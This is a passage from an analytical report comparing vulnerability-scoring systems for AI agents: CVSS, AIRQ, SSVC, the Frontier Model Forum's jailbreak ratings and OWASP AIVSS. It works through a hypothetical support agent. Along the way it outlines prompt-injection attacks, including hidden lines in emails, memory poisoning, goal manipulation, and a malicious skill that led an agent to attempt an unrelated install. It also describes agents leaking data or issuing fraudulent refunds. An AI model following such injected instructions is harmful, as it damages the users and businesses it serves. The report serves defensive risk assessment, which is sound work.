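| Privilege abuse | 4 | 1.75 | 4.08 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 19 | 1.32 | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 10 | 1.00 | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 5.1 |

Data exposure and supply chain skills are rated Low under CVSS but Medium under SARS. Both types average only 1.00 on Blast Radius, so it does not explain the difference. Their SARS scores come mainly from Instruction Fidelity Risk and Chain Amplification. The samples include only five skills of one type and four of the other.

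SARS gives higher scores than CVSS here, but both rank the types in the same order, except that supply chain and data exposure switch places. The SARS averages for those two types differ by only 0.02. On the leaderboard, however, CVSS rates 164 skills High or Critical, compared with 48 for SARS. The comparison is somewhat artificial because CVSS is not meant for malicious skills.

The benchmark's sandbox tests provide more direct evidence that tools matter. When the team ran some of the flagged skills, most confirmed attacks used tools that run commands, write files, install skills or start other agents. Tools that only read data produced almost none. These counts come from log entries, so one attack can be counted many times if the agent gets stuck in a loop.

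In one test, a skill that claimed to update other skills led the agent to try to install an unrelated trading program. The attempt failed because the agent lacked administrator rights. The researchers concluded that it would have succeeded on a machine that grants those rights without a password, as many automated build systems do.

Read-only tools still count toward the blast radius. In configuration D, sending an email leaks an address only if another tool has read it. *Recursive Governance* therefore gives even internal read access a small weight in its tool score.

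### Blast radius in the AIRQ survey

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) measures blast radius differently. The security vendor Adversa AI leads the project and applied the method to 100 agents in *AIRQ* (2026). The company sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in how dangerous they appear.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* rates six factors from 0 to 4 and converts their weighted average to a scale of 1 to 10. Code execution and network access each count for 20%. File access, credentials, autonomous actions and access to deployment systems each count for 15%.

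In configuration D, the support agent could reasonably get a 3 on every factor except deployment, where it gets a 0. That gives it a blast radius of 6.4, in AIRQ's High band. Without the code tool, it might keep a 3 for autonomous actions and get a 1 for network access, which would lower its blast radius to 1.6, in the Low band. Yet it could still issue fraudulent refunds and email customers' addresses to an attacker. AIRQ's weights suit coding agents better than agents that handle money or personal data.

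*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a Blast Radius Index that combines data theft, file changes and privilege escalation. It has a similar gap, because a fraudulent refund might not raise the score.

AIRQ's headline score is easy to misread because it rises with blast radius, and higher scores are meant to be better. It measures how much capability an organization can adopt given the agent's defenses. With *A* for attack surface (how exposed the agent is to attack), *B* for blast radius and *D* for defenses, the formula is:

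AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

If two agents both have an attack surface of 5 and weak defenses rated 3, the one with a blast radius of 2 scores 1.4 and the one with a blast radius of 8 scores 5.7. The second agent gets the better score even though an attacker could do far more damage with it. For vulnerability scoring, only the separate blast radius figure is useful.

### Whether blast radius counts the same harm twice

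One objection to adding blast radius is that Scope and the impact metrics already cover it. If giving the support agent a code tool raises all three impacts to High, adding points for the same tool would count its harm twice.

The published averages for malicious skills give some support to this objection. Across the seven types, Blast Radius and the CVSS 4.0 score have a correlation of about 0.90. This evidence is limited because it rests on seven averages and the same language model supplied both sets of ratings.

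A more direct test is to change the blast radius and see whether the CVSS score also changes. Removing the code tool from configuration D lowers both, so the two measures overlap there. Removing the refund tool reduces the blast radius but leaves the CVSS score at 8.1. The mailbox and the document store also get the same score, although an attacker obtains different things from each. In these last two cases, blast radius adds information to the CVSS score.

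Scope fills only part of this gap. If the code tool lets an attacker damage other machines on the shop's network, Scope becomes Changed and the score rises from 8.1 to 9.0, whether the attacker can damage one other machine or 50.

Shared credentials can keep Scope from changing. An analyst could extend the shared-credentials rule in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) to the database password on the agent's machine, and apply the valid-path rule to the refund tool. Both connections let damage spread further, yet both support scoring Scope as Unchanged.

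Other scoring systems also have overlapping metrics. AIRQ counts shell access under both attack surface and blast radius because the first measures how easily an attacker can reach the shell and the second measures how much damage it allows. That distinction is sound, but it does not separate blast radius from the CVSS impact metrics, which also measure damage. Partly because Data Gravity and Action Irreversibility often rise with the CVSS impacts, *SkillVetBench* (Hossain et al.) gives them lower weights, which reduces double counting but does not remove it.

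The objection is therefore a good reason not to add points for blast radius to a finished CVSS score. It does not apply if the vendor publishes the blast radius beside the score, as a list of what the agent's built-in tools can read and change, and which of their actions cannot be undone. Each customer would then need to check what its own stored credentials permit, and add those credentials and any connected agents to the list.

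## Extending CVSS by its own rules, and doing without a single score

Defenders of CVSS can reply that FIRST never meant the base score to cover many of the things it misses. An agent's approval settings, memory and stored credentials vary between organizations, and FIRST leaves such differences to customers, who are supposed to add their own temporal and environmental metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* warns that skipping this step may lead customers to set the wrong priorities. On this view, an organization that takes the vendor's 8.1 as its own score is misusing the system.

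The environmental metrics do distinguish between the support agent's configurations, but they mostly reuse the eight base metrics, so they miss most of what those metrics miss.

### Temporal metrics

Version 3.1 has three temporal metrics.

| Metric | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit Code Maturity | How usable the available attack code is | High 1, Functional 0.97, Proof-of-Concept 0.94, Unproven 0.91 |
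| Remediation Level | Whether a fix exists | Unavailable 1, Workaround 0.97, Temporary Fix 0.96, Official Fix 0.95 |
| Report Confidence | How certain the flaw and its details are | Confirmed 1, Reasonable 0.96, Unknown 0.92 |

The analyst multiplies the base score by the three weights and rounds up. No weight is above 1, so these metrics can only lower a score, by about 20% at most.

Exploit Code Maturity is hard to apply to prompt injection because the exploit is ordinary prose. Once someone publishes a wording that works, an unskilled attacker can paste it into an email. FIRST rates a flaw High if it needs no exploit code and the details are widely available. But a wording that works in only 5% of emails also resembles Proof-of-Concept, which covers techniques that are "not functional in all situations". Configuration D scores 8.1 under High and 7.7 under Proof-of-Concept.

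Remediation Level is similarly hard to assign. An Official Fix is a complete solution from the vendor, and a retrained model that obeys the hidden line less often may not be one. The choice hardly affects the score, because the values for Temporary Fix and Official Fix differ by only 0.01.

### Rescoring configurations A and D

The environmental metrics come in two kinds. Modified base metrics replace the vendor's eight values with the customer's own. Security requirements weight confidentiality, integrity and availability by how much each matters on the affected system, using 0.5 for Low, 1 for Medium and 1.5 for High.

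The security requirements enter the equation through a modified impact sub-score (MISS). In the formula, CR, IR and AR are the weights of the three requirements, and MC, MI and MA are the weights of the modified impacts:

MISS = 1 − (1 − CR × MC) × (1 − IR × MI) × (1 − AR × MA), up to a maximum of 0.915

With Scope Unchanged, the rest of the calculation is the same as for the base score.

Suppose the vendor publishes only the worst-case score of 8.1, which assumes configuration D. The shop in configuration A can change User Interaction to Required, because a person approves each reply. It can also lower Integrity to Low and Availability to None, because its agent cannot issue refunds or run code.

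Under FIRST's guide, the Confidentiality Requirement is Medium because home addresses are not public but are probably not the shop's most sensitive data. Under the same guide, the Integrity Requirement is High for systems that hold personal information, and the Availability Requirement is Medium if the shop has no backup agent and needs this one running again within one to five days.

For configuration A:

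- MISS = 1 − (1 − 1 × 0.56) × (1 − 1.5 × 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.7052
- Modified Impact = 6.42 × 0.7052 = 4.527
- Modified Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.620
- Environmental score = 4.527 + 1.620 = 6.147, which rounds up to 6.2

The shop in configuration D keeps all eight of the vendor's values. Its Integrity Requirement is also High. Its Confidentiality Requirement is High too if the two passwords on the agent's machine are unencrypted, since FIRST recommends High for any system that stores unencrypted credentials.

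For configuration D:

- MISS = 1 − (1 − 1.5 × 0.56) × (1 − 1.5 × 0.56) × (1 − 1 × 0.56) = 0.989, which the maximum reduces to 0.915
- Modified Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.874
- Modified Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221
- Environmental score = 5.874 + 2.221 = 8.095, which rounds up to 8.1

| | Configuration A | Configuration D |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's published score | 8.1 | 8.1 |
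| With modified base metrics | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| With security requirements as well | 6.2 | 8.1 |

Customers can therefore use the environmental metrics to undo much of the harm of publishing one score for four configurations. FIRST allows them to raise values as well as lower them, so if the vendor had published 5.9 for configuration A, the shop in configuration D could have corrected it to 8.1.

The maximum of 0.915 seriously limits the scoring of agents with powerful tools. Configuration D has already reached it, so the shop cannot raise its score by declaring its data more important. The maximum can also hide an improvement. If fraudulent refunds make Integrity High, removing the code tool would lower the modified score from 8.1 to 7.4, but the High Integrity Requirement would bring it back up to 8.1.

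The shop in configuration D can still raise its score to 9.1 by setting Modified Scope to Changed, if the code tool could damage other machines on its network. A vendor who chose Changed in the base score would get 9.0, because the environmental formula has slightly different constants. FIRST adjusted those constants in version 3.1 after finding that raising an impact could lower the score, in one case from 5.6 to 5.5.

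Setting the requirements also takes judgment. If the shop in configuration A treated addresses as its most sensitive data and set the Confidentiality Requirement to High, its score would rise from 6.2 to 7.4.

A common adjustment to Attack Vector doesn't suit agents that read outside mail. FIRST lets a customer change the metric from Network to Adjacent if the vulnerable component is on a secure network unreachable from the internet. A shop could put the support agent behind a firewall, but strangers' emails would still reach it, so Attack Vector should stay at Network.

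Other facts about an agent don't fit any CVSS metric. User Interaction is scored as Required whether the reviewer catches 5% of harmful drafts or 76%. No environmental metric records how long a false note stays in memory or how many systems the agent can reach.

### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 settles some of the disputes over the support agent's score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) limits Attack Complexity to the steps an attacker must take to get past security measures, regardless of the number of attempts. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise from how a system is set up and runs. Its values are None and Present, and FIRST uses Present for race conditions, where the attacker may have to try several times.

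An email that works 5% of the time fits the value Present for Attack Requirements in CVSS v4.0 well, because the attacker does not control how the model responds on each attempt. An analyst could still argue for High Attack Complexity if the vendor trained the model to ignore instructions in emails, since that training is a security measure. FIRST does not specify a success rate at which Present becomes None.

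Version 4.0 also makes free accounts easier to score. Under its rules, an account that people can create for themselves generally does not count as a privilege if the attacker can create one as part of the attack. In version 3.1, FIRST's VMware example suggested that an easily obtained account still counts.

Passive, one of the newer User Interaction values, fits EchoLeak because the user unknowingly brings the attacker's email into Copilot's context. FIRST gives a similar example of Passive, in which a user runs an application that calls a malicious program someone has planted on the system. Approving a draft is closer to Active.

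CVSS version 4.0 drops Scope and rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to subsequent systems. The analyst can therefore record a fraudulent refund as damage to the payment system without first deciding whether the refund tool is a valid path across a boundary. But the analyst still has to decide which components belong to the agent. Some analysts might count the order database as part of the vulnerable system, and others might count it as a subsequent system.

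FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retires two of the temporal metrics, Remediation Level and Report Confidence. Releasing a patch therefore no longer lowers the score of a flaw whose effects may still be in an agent's memory.

Version 4.0 also adds six supplemental metrics, which never change the score. Customers decide how much weight to give them, if any. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, described four that bear on agents:

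- Safety is about whether exploiting the flaw could injure someone, and its values are Present and Negligible.
- Automatable is about whether an attacker can automate the attack on a large scale.
- Recovery describes how the system resumes service after an attack: automatically, with a user's help or not at all.
- Value Density describes how much an attacker gains from a single exploit. The value is Diffuse for little and Concentrated for a lot.

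The table gives reasonable values for the support agent, counting the order database as part of the vulnerable system.

| Version 4.0 metric | Configuration A | Configuration D |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low |
| Attack Requirements | Present | Present |
| User Interaction | Active | None |
| Vulnerable system: confidentiality, integrity, availability | High, Low, None | High, High, High |
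| Subsequent systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability | None, None, None | Low, High, None |
| Safety | Negligible | Negligible |
| Automatable | No | Yes |
| Recovery | Automatic | User |
| Value Density | Diffuse | Concentrated |

These values describe the difference between the two configurations better than version 3.1 does. Value Density comes closest to measuring reach, but it has only two values, so it cannot show the effect of removing one tool. The subsequent systems also share one set of impact values, so damage to five systems can be rated the same as damage to one.

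There is still no metric for persistence. Recovery describes how a service resumes, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps running with a false note in its memory. User Interaction is still the only metric that reflects autonomy.

CVSS version 4.0 covers harm to people more fully than version 3.1. Vendors can use its Safety metric to warn that an attacker could make a building-management agent injure someone. Customers can also record danger to people in the environmental metrics, which, unlike the Safety metric, affect the score. CVSS still does not cover financial losses.

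### Adding new metrics

CVSS has its own procedure for adding what it lacks. FIRST introduced an extensions framework in version 3.1, after someone proposed a way to derive a privacy impact from existing metrics, and FIRST's guide to version 4.0 keeps the framework. The version 3.1 rules are short:

- An extension must not change the formulas, constants or definitions of existing metrics.
- New metrics must go in new groups.
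- A new group may have a score from 0.0 to 10.0, but the score must adjust the existing CVSS scores.
- The new values go in a separate vector string, which starts with the extension's identifier and version number.

The CVSS group offers advice on extensions but does not officially approve them. FIRST says its website will list validated ones, each with a name, a description and a link to an authoritative page. The guide mentions privacy, safety, cars and healthcare, but not AI, as possible subjects for extensions. It is unclear whether the group has since begun work on an extension for AI agents.

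An extension could cover autonomy, persistence and reach with five metrics. The extension below is a made-up example, not a FIRST standard or a proposal from any organization.

| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Oversight (OV) | P: a person approves each action; D: a person can cancel during a delay; M: only an automated check; N: no check |
| Survival (SV) | T: planted text lasts until the task ends; S: until the session ends; R: until someone removes it |
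| Cleanup (CL) | P: the patch ends the effect; D: a documented cleanup ends it; U: unknown |
| Reach (RX) | A: the agent's own data; O: the owner's other systems; T: third parties as well |
| Tool Effects (TE) | R: tools only read; C: they make changes that someone can undo; I: some changes are irreversible |

For configuration D, the vendor would publish the ordinary CVSS vector string, which describes a network attack with High complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, Scope Unchanged and three High impacts. A second string would hold the extension's values:

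`AGENT:0.1/OV:N/SV:R/CL:U/RX:T/TE:I`

The CVSS string still gives 8.1, and any existing CVSS calculator can read it. The vendor could add an extension vector for each of the other configurations, so that each shop could find the one that matches its own.

| Configuration | Extension vector |
|---|---|
| A | AGENT:0.1/OV:P/SV:T/CL:P/RX:O/TE:C |
| B | AGENT:0.1/OV:N/SV:T/CL:P/RX:T/TE:I |
| C | AGENT:0.1/OV:N/SV:R/CL:U/RX:T/TE:I |
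| D | AGENT:0.1/OV:N/SV:R/CL:U/RX:T/TE:I |

Configurations B and C can both have a base score of 6.5, but the extension shows that only C has a persistence problem. For an organization using configuration C, CL:U means that nobody has shown the patch to be enough, so it should also search the agent's memory.

Configurations C and D have identical extension vectors, because being able to email outsiders is enough for the top values of Reach and Tool Effects. These categories have a ceiling, just as the CVSS impact metrics do, so the shop would still need a list of the agent's tools and credentials.

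The example has no score of its own because its values are ordered categories with no known distances between them. FIRST's rules would allow a score, and OWASP's AIVSS adds an uplift to a CVSS score. No one has tested whether different analysts would choose the same values. A fair test would have several people rate the same agents independently, as Wunder and colleagues did with conventional flaws.

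### SSVC: an action instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a recommended action instead of a number. Jonathan Spring, who criticized the arithmetic in CVSS, developed it with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The analyst works through a decision tree, and each combination of answers leads to an action. The tree used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has four questions.

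| Decision point | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: is anyone exploiting the flaw? | None, proof of concept, active |
| Automatable: can an attacker reliably automate the attack? | No, yes |
| Technical impact: how much control does the attacker gain over the vulnerable component? | Partial, total |
| Mission and well-being: how badly could the organization's essential work or the public suffer? | Low, medium, high |

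The least urgent action is Track, which means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule. Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and Act means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

Suppose a researcher has published an email that works against the support agent. The shop in configuration D would follow this path:

1. Exploitation is at the proof-of-concept stage, because no attacks have come to light.
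2. The attack is automatable, because a script can send the email to many shops.
3. The technical impact is total, because the code tool gives the attacker control of the agent's machine.
4. The effect on mission and well-being is medium. The shop could keep trading without the agent, but leaked addresses and fraudulent refunds would do real harm.

The result is Track*. If criminals start using the email, the first answer changes to active and the result becomes Act.

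In configuration A, the technical impact is partial, and the attack is not automatable because a person must approve each leak. The other two answers are unchanged, so the result is Track, and it stays Track even if criminals start using the email. Both shops received the same 8.1 score from the vendor, but their SSVC decisions differ.

SSVC also makes the dispute over EchoLeak's score matter less, because an organization can reach a decision without choosing between Microsoft's 9.3 and the NVD's 7.5. In CISA's tree, the answers in the flaw's CVE record (no exploitation, automatable, partial impact) lead to Attend if the effect on mission and well-being is high and to Track otherwise.

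The tree specifies an action for every path, so it needs no arithmetic on ordered categories. Its designers still have to choose the action for each path, and some choices are debatable. For example, the shop in configuration D gets Track*, which keeps it on its normal patching schedule even though a stranger could run code on its machine. A shop that finds this too relaxed can change the action for that path.

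Organizations can also add questions to the tree. An organization whose agents have long-term memory could ask whether text planted in that memory survives the patch, and make "patch and search the memory" the action if it does. CISA's tree has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths, and one more yes-or-no question would double that to 72, so the organization could not add many.

SSVC is less useful to vendors because the last answer depends on the customer, so a vendor cannot publish one action for everyone. The categories are also broad. If configuration D gained a tool for bank transfers, the technical impact would still be total, and the action would change only if the shop raised its answer about mission and well-being.

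### The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak ratings

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, it has four factors:

- capability gain, or what the jailbreak unlocks
- capability scope, or how broad or powerful that capability is
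- ease of deployment, or how easily someone can use the jailbreak
- ease of discovery, or how easily others can find and reproduce it

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, describes a CVSS-style system for grading AI jailbreaks. Capability gain and capability scope are about severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery are closer to likelihood. Organizations can use the scores to rank successful jailbreaks by risk and decide what to fix first.

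Recording severity and likelihood separately would also let an analyst of the support agent record that the hidden line works in 5% of emails without making the leaked address seem less serious. Adding the scores into a single total would lose some of that benefit, because a dangerous attack that few people can reproduce could get the same total as a mild one that anyone can copy. Publishing the separate scores beside any total would avoid this.

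The draft rates what a jailbreak gets out of a model, but the harm from an agent also depends on its tools and permissions, so the draft is not a substitute for CVSS. Kumari notes that Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until December 21, 2026.

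## The OWASP scoring system for AI agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP produces a single number for an agent, rather than a vector or a recommended action. It starts from a flaw's CVSS v4.0 base score and adds points for what the agent can do.

AIVSS is unfinished. Version 0.5 is dated July 30, 2025 (TrustThink, *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, 2025). Project leader Huang presented it as an initial release and asked the community to help improve it (*Decoding the Future of AI Security*). OWASP planned to publish version 1.0 next, but after more than 1,000 public comments it instead released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). The vendor Spektion still listed version 0.8 in mid-2026, and no later version appears to have come out.

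### The formula and its inputs

The formula in version 0.8 is:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F* / 10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS v4.0 base score, *F* is the sum of ten factor ratings, *T* is the threat multiplier and *M* is the mitigation factor. The amount added to *B*, called the uplift, fills part of the gap between *B* and 10, and fills more of it when the agent is more capable. The result is rounded to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

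The analyst rates each factor 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses natural language to answer questions, not to act | Natural language drives its plans and tool use |
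| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Acts on broad signals from its environment |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation under strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
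| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes, such as one account per tool | Takes on new roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. OWASP sets the default as high as 0.97 because a prompt injection is usually plain text that anyone can reuse, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

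The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or weak defenses, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1 because defenses for agents are often incomplete or untested.

OWASP's AIVSS accepts CVSS v4.0 scores as input but not v3.1 scores, because the two versions have different metrics. OWASP considers v4.0's separate ratings for damage to other systems particularly important for agents, since an attack on one agent often spreads to connected agents and services. Most CVEs have no v4.0 score, so an analyst will often have to score the flaw again before using AIVSS.

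### Memory poisoning and goal manipulation

OWASP works through one example for each of ten risks. In the memory example, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the reference database of a company's public relations agent, and the agent starts leaking internal information. The flaw's CVSS score is 5.8. OWASP rates six factors 1 (Autonomy, Language, Context, Opacity, Persistence and Self-modification), three factors 0.5 (Tools, Non-determinism and Multi-agent), and Identity 0, so *F* is 7.5.

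- Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06
- AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

The flaw goes from Medium to High, just short of Critical.

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker uses a series of prompts to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the harm is minor and the attack takes skill. Six factors are rated 1 (Language, Context, Non-determinism, Opacity, Persistence and Self-modification) and Autonomy is rated 0.5, so *F* is 6.5.

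- Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

Here the flaw's rating rises from Low to High, and most of the score comes from the uplift. According to OWASP, a result like this means the agent's setup is the main source of risk. OWASP recommends restricting the agent over patching the flaw, for example by shortening the agent's memory or increasing human oversight.

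The High rating depends on a doubtful Self-modification score of 1. OWASP gives this score because the assistant "updates its own goal state", but under OWASP's rubric a 1 is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. This assistant has no tools for doing so. A Self-modification score of 0.5 would lower the overall score to 6.7, and a 0 would lower it to 6.3, both Medium.

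The CVSS score of 2.1 is also questionable. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant. But CVSS counts only people other than the attacker, so the value should be None, which would raise the base score, unless someone else has to take part. In version 0.5, OWASP noted that analysts could adjust this value, since an attacker can also plant the text somewhere the agent will read it. The two errors change the score in opposite directions.

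### All ten examples

The table lists OWASP's ten examples, with the scores from version 0.5 for comparison. All the version 0.8 scores assume a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective mitigation.

| Risk | CVSS v4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.8 | AIVSS 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
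| Exploitation of multi-agent systems | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Supply chain attack | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

Seven of the ten examples are Critical under AIVSS 0.8 and the other three are High. Under CVSS, three are Critical and the rest are spread across High, Medium and Low. AIVSS would therefore give a security team less help in deciding what to fix first.

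The uplift barely changes the order of the flaws in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP says it can change the order of a list significantly. Only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, and the uplift also breaks the tie between the two flaws with a CVSS score of 9.4.

The ten factor ratings also make little difference to the severity labels. Each of the ten examples would keep its severity band if its factor sum were replaced with the average, 7.65. Opacity is 1 in all ten examples and Autonomy is 1 in nine, so these two factors mostly raise every score by a similar proportion of the gap.

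### High scores for minor flaws

A flaw with no impact under CVSS has a *B* of 0. If all ten factors are 1 and there is no mitigation, the formula still gives it 0 + 10 × 1 × 0.97 = 9.7, which is a Critical score.

AIVSS is meant for actual vulnerabilities, so this exact case should be rare. But OWASP's report format allows a base score of 0, and CVSS can give a 0 to attacks that do real harm, such as one that only runs up model costs. AIVSS would give such an attack a high score, which may be closer to the truth, but the score would come entirely from the agent's capabilities, not the size of the bill.

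The more common problem is that trivial flaws in capable agents get high scores. If an agent has a factor sum of 7.5, the default threat multiplier and no mitigation, every flaw in it scores at least 7.3 and is therefore rated High or Critical. Any flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more is rated Critical.

OWASP argues that a low CVSS score can be misleading for an agent because its autonomy and tools multiply the effects of a technical flaw. This is true of some flaws, such as a prompt injection that gives an attacker control of the agent, but not of flaws that the agent's powers cannot make worse, such as a bug that reveals the software's version number. An analyst could give a flaw of the second kind low factor ratings, because OWASP describes the uplift as specific to each vulnerability. But the rubric mostly describes the agent, so an analyst who followed it literally would give every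 flaw in that agent the same ratings.

OWASP's examples score some factors by the attack and others by the agent. In the supply chain example, Language is 0 because the attack works through code, even though the targeted agent presumably takes instructions in natural language. Tools is 1 because the agent has broad access to the system.

### Compression at the top of the scale

The uplift cannot exceed the gap between the CVSS score and 10. At a base score of 9.4, it is therefore at most 0.6, or 0.58 with the default threat multiplier. The scores for a simple agent and a highly capable one can then differ by only about half a point, although the damage they could do may differ greatly.

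The table applies the rubric to the support agent. The factor sums are 4.0 for configuration A, 5.0 for B, 5.5 for C and 7.0 for D. These sums assume partial logs, weak guardrails and no contact with other agents. Autonomy rises from 0 to 1 in B, and Persistence rises from 0.5 to 1 in C. In D, Tools rises from 0.5 to 1 and Self-modification from 0 to 1 because the agent can run code. The three base scores are hypothetical and show how the uplift changes.

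| Configuration | Factor sum | Base score 4.0 | Base score 7.0 | Base score 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts replies for approval | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| B: sends replies itself | 5.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| C: also keeps long-term memory | 5.5 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| D: also issues refunds and runs code | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

Unlike the CVSS base score, AIVSS can give the four shops different scores for the same flaw. Scores for configurations A and D differ by 1.8 points when the base score is 4.0, but by only 0.3 when it is 9.0. If the vendor publishes a single base score, FIRST's rules require it to reflect the worst case, configuration D. That base score is likely to be high, in which case the shops' AIVSS scores would differ only slightly.

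OWASP says that differences within a band should not affect priorities. By that standard, all four configurations have the same priority at a base score of 9.0.

The ratings also have limits. Configuration A gets 0 for Autonomy no matter how many harmful drafts the reviewer misses, and any agent with long-term memory gets 1 for Persistence no matter how quickly planted text fades from that memory. Removing the refund tool from configuration D leaves its Tools rating at 1.

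### Mitigation and the cap at 6.7

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. The score cannot exceed 10 before mitigation, so strong mitigation caps the final score at 6.7 (Medium), and partial mitigation caps it at 8.3 (High).

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor can lower the AIVSS score well below it. In the tool misuse example, an attacker makes an agent infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, and strong mitigation lowers the AIVSS score from 9.9 to 6.6.

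OWASP stops at 0.67 because it holds that agents can behave in ways that no tested defense fully anticipates. It describes the value as provisional and plans to adjust it when organizations report how well their defenses work. That is a reason to keep the score above zero, but it doesn't justify choosing a one-third reduction or applying the same reduction to every flaw. A defense that blocks one attack completely and one that makes another attack somewhat harder could both count as strong.

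OWASP also defines partial mitigation loosely, including defenses that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. Yet it tells analysts to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated defenses. An analyst who followed the definition could count an untested email filter as partial mitigation and lower the tool misuse score from 9.9 to 8.2, removing its Critical label.

Human approval can lower the score in three places. In configuration A of the support agent, it changes the CVSS User Interaction metric, sets Autonomy to 0, and could count as mitigation. OWASP does not tell analysts to count it in only one of them.

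### Equal weights and double counting

All ten factors have the same weight, so in the memory example, lowering any factor from 1 to 0 takes 0.4 points off the score. Giving the agent complete logs would therefore lower the score as much as removing its long-term memory, although logs would not stop the agent from acting on the poisoned data.

The main argument for this design is simplicity. In version 0.5, OWASP said that it chose the three-point scale to make ratings repeatable and less ambiguous. Version 0.8 also has a table of the factors that matter most for each risk, which for memory manipulation are Persistence, Context and Opacity. Although OWASP describes its approach as "weighted", the formula does not use this table, so those three factors count no more than the other seven.

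The formula can also count an agent's reach twice. OWASP tells analysts to base the CVSS ratings for damage to other systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools and its connections to other agents. The Tools, Multi-agent and Identity factors then raise *F* for much the same reason. In the cascading failures example, the CVSS score already includes High impacts on downstream agents, and the Multi-agent factor is 1 because those agents are connected. Setting that factor to 0 would lower the overall score from 9.4 to 9.1.

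The overlap is larger in the memory example. OWASP rates Integrity High in the CVSS score because the attack permanently corrupts the agent's memory. It then rates Context, Persistence and Self-modification at 1 each, all because of the same poisoned database. Without those three ratings, the score would be 7.6 instead of 8.9.

Some overlap is defensible, since a flaw's impact and an agent's capabilities differ even when they have the same cause. OWASP illustrates this with an SQL injection flaw that scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. The same flaw is much more dangerous in an agent that can also interpret the stolen data and email it to a competitor. But CVSS v4.0 can already record part of that extra danger, and OWASP gives no rule for excluding from *F* what *B* already includes.

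Another objection applies to the whole AIVSS formula, which adds and multiplies ordinal ratings. Spring and his colleagues criticized CVSS for the same practice. OWASP rightly warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so users should not average them or read much into small differences, but this warning covers only how the scores are used, not how they are calculated.

Publishing the inputs would make these problems easier to spot. Version 0.5 included a short vector showing the CVSS score and the factor sum. In version 0.8, the main output is a single number and analysts may leave out the inputs, although the machine-readable report format still requires them. Without the inputs, a reader can't tell a serious flaw in a simple program from a trivial one in a powerful agent, because both could score 7.1.

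### Version 0.5 and the payments study

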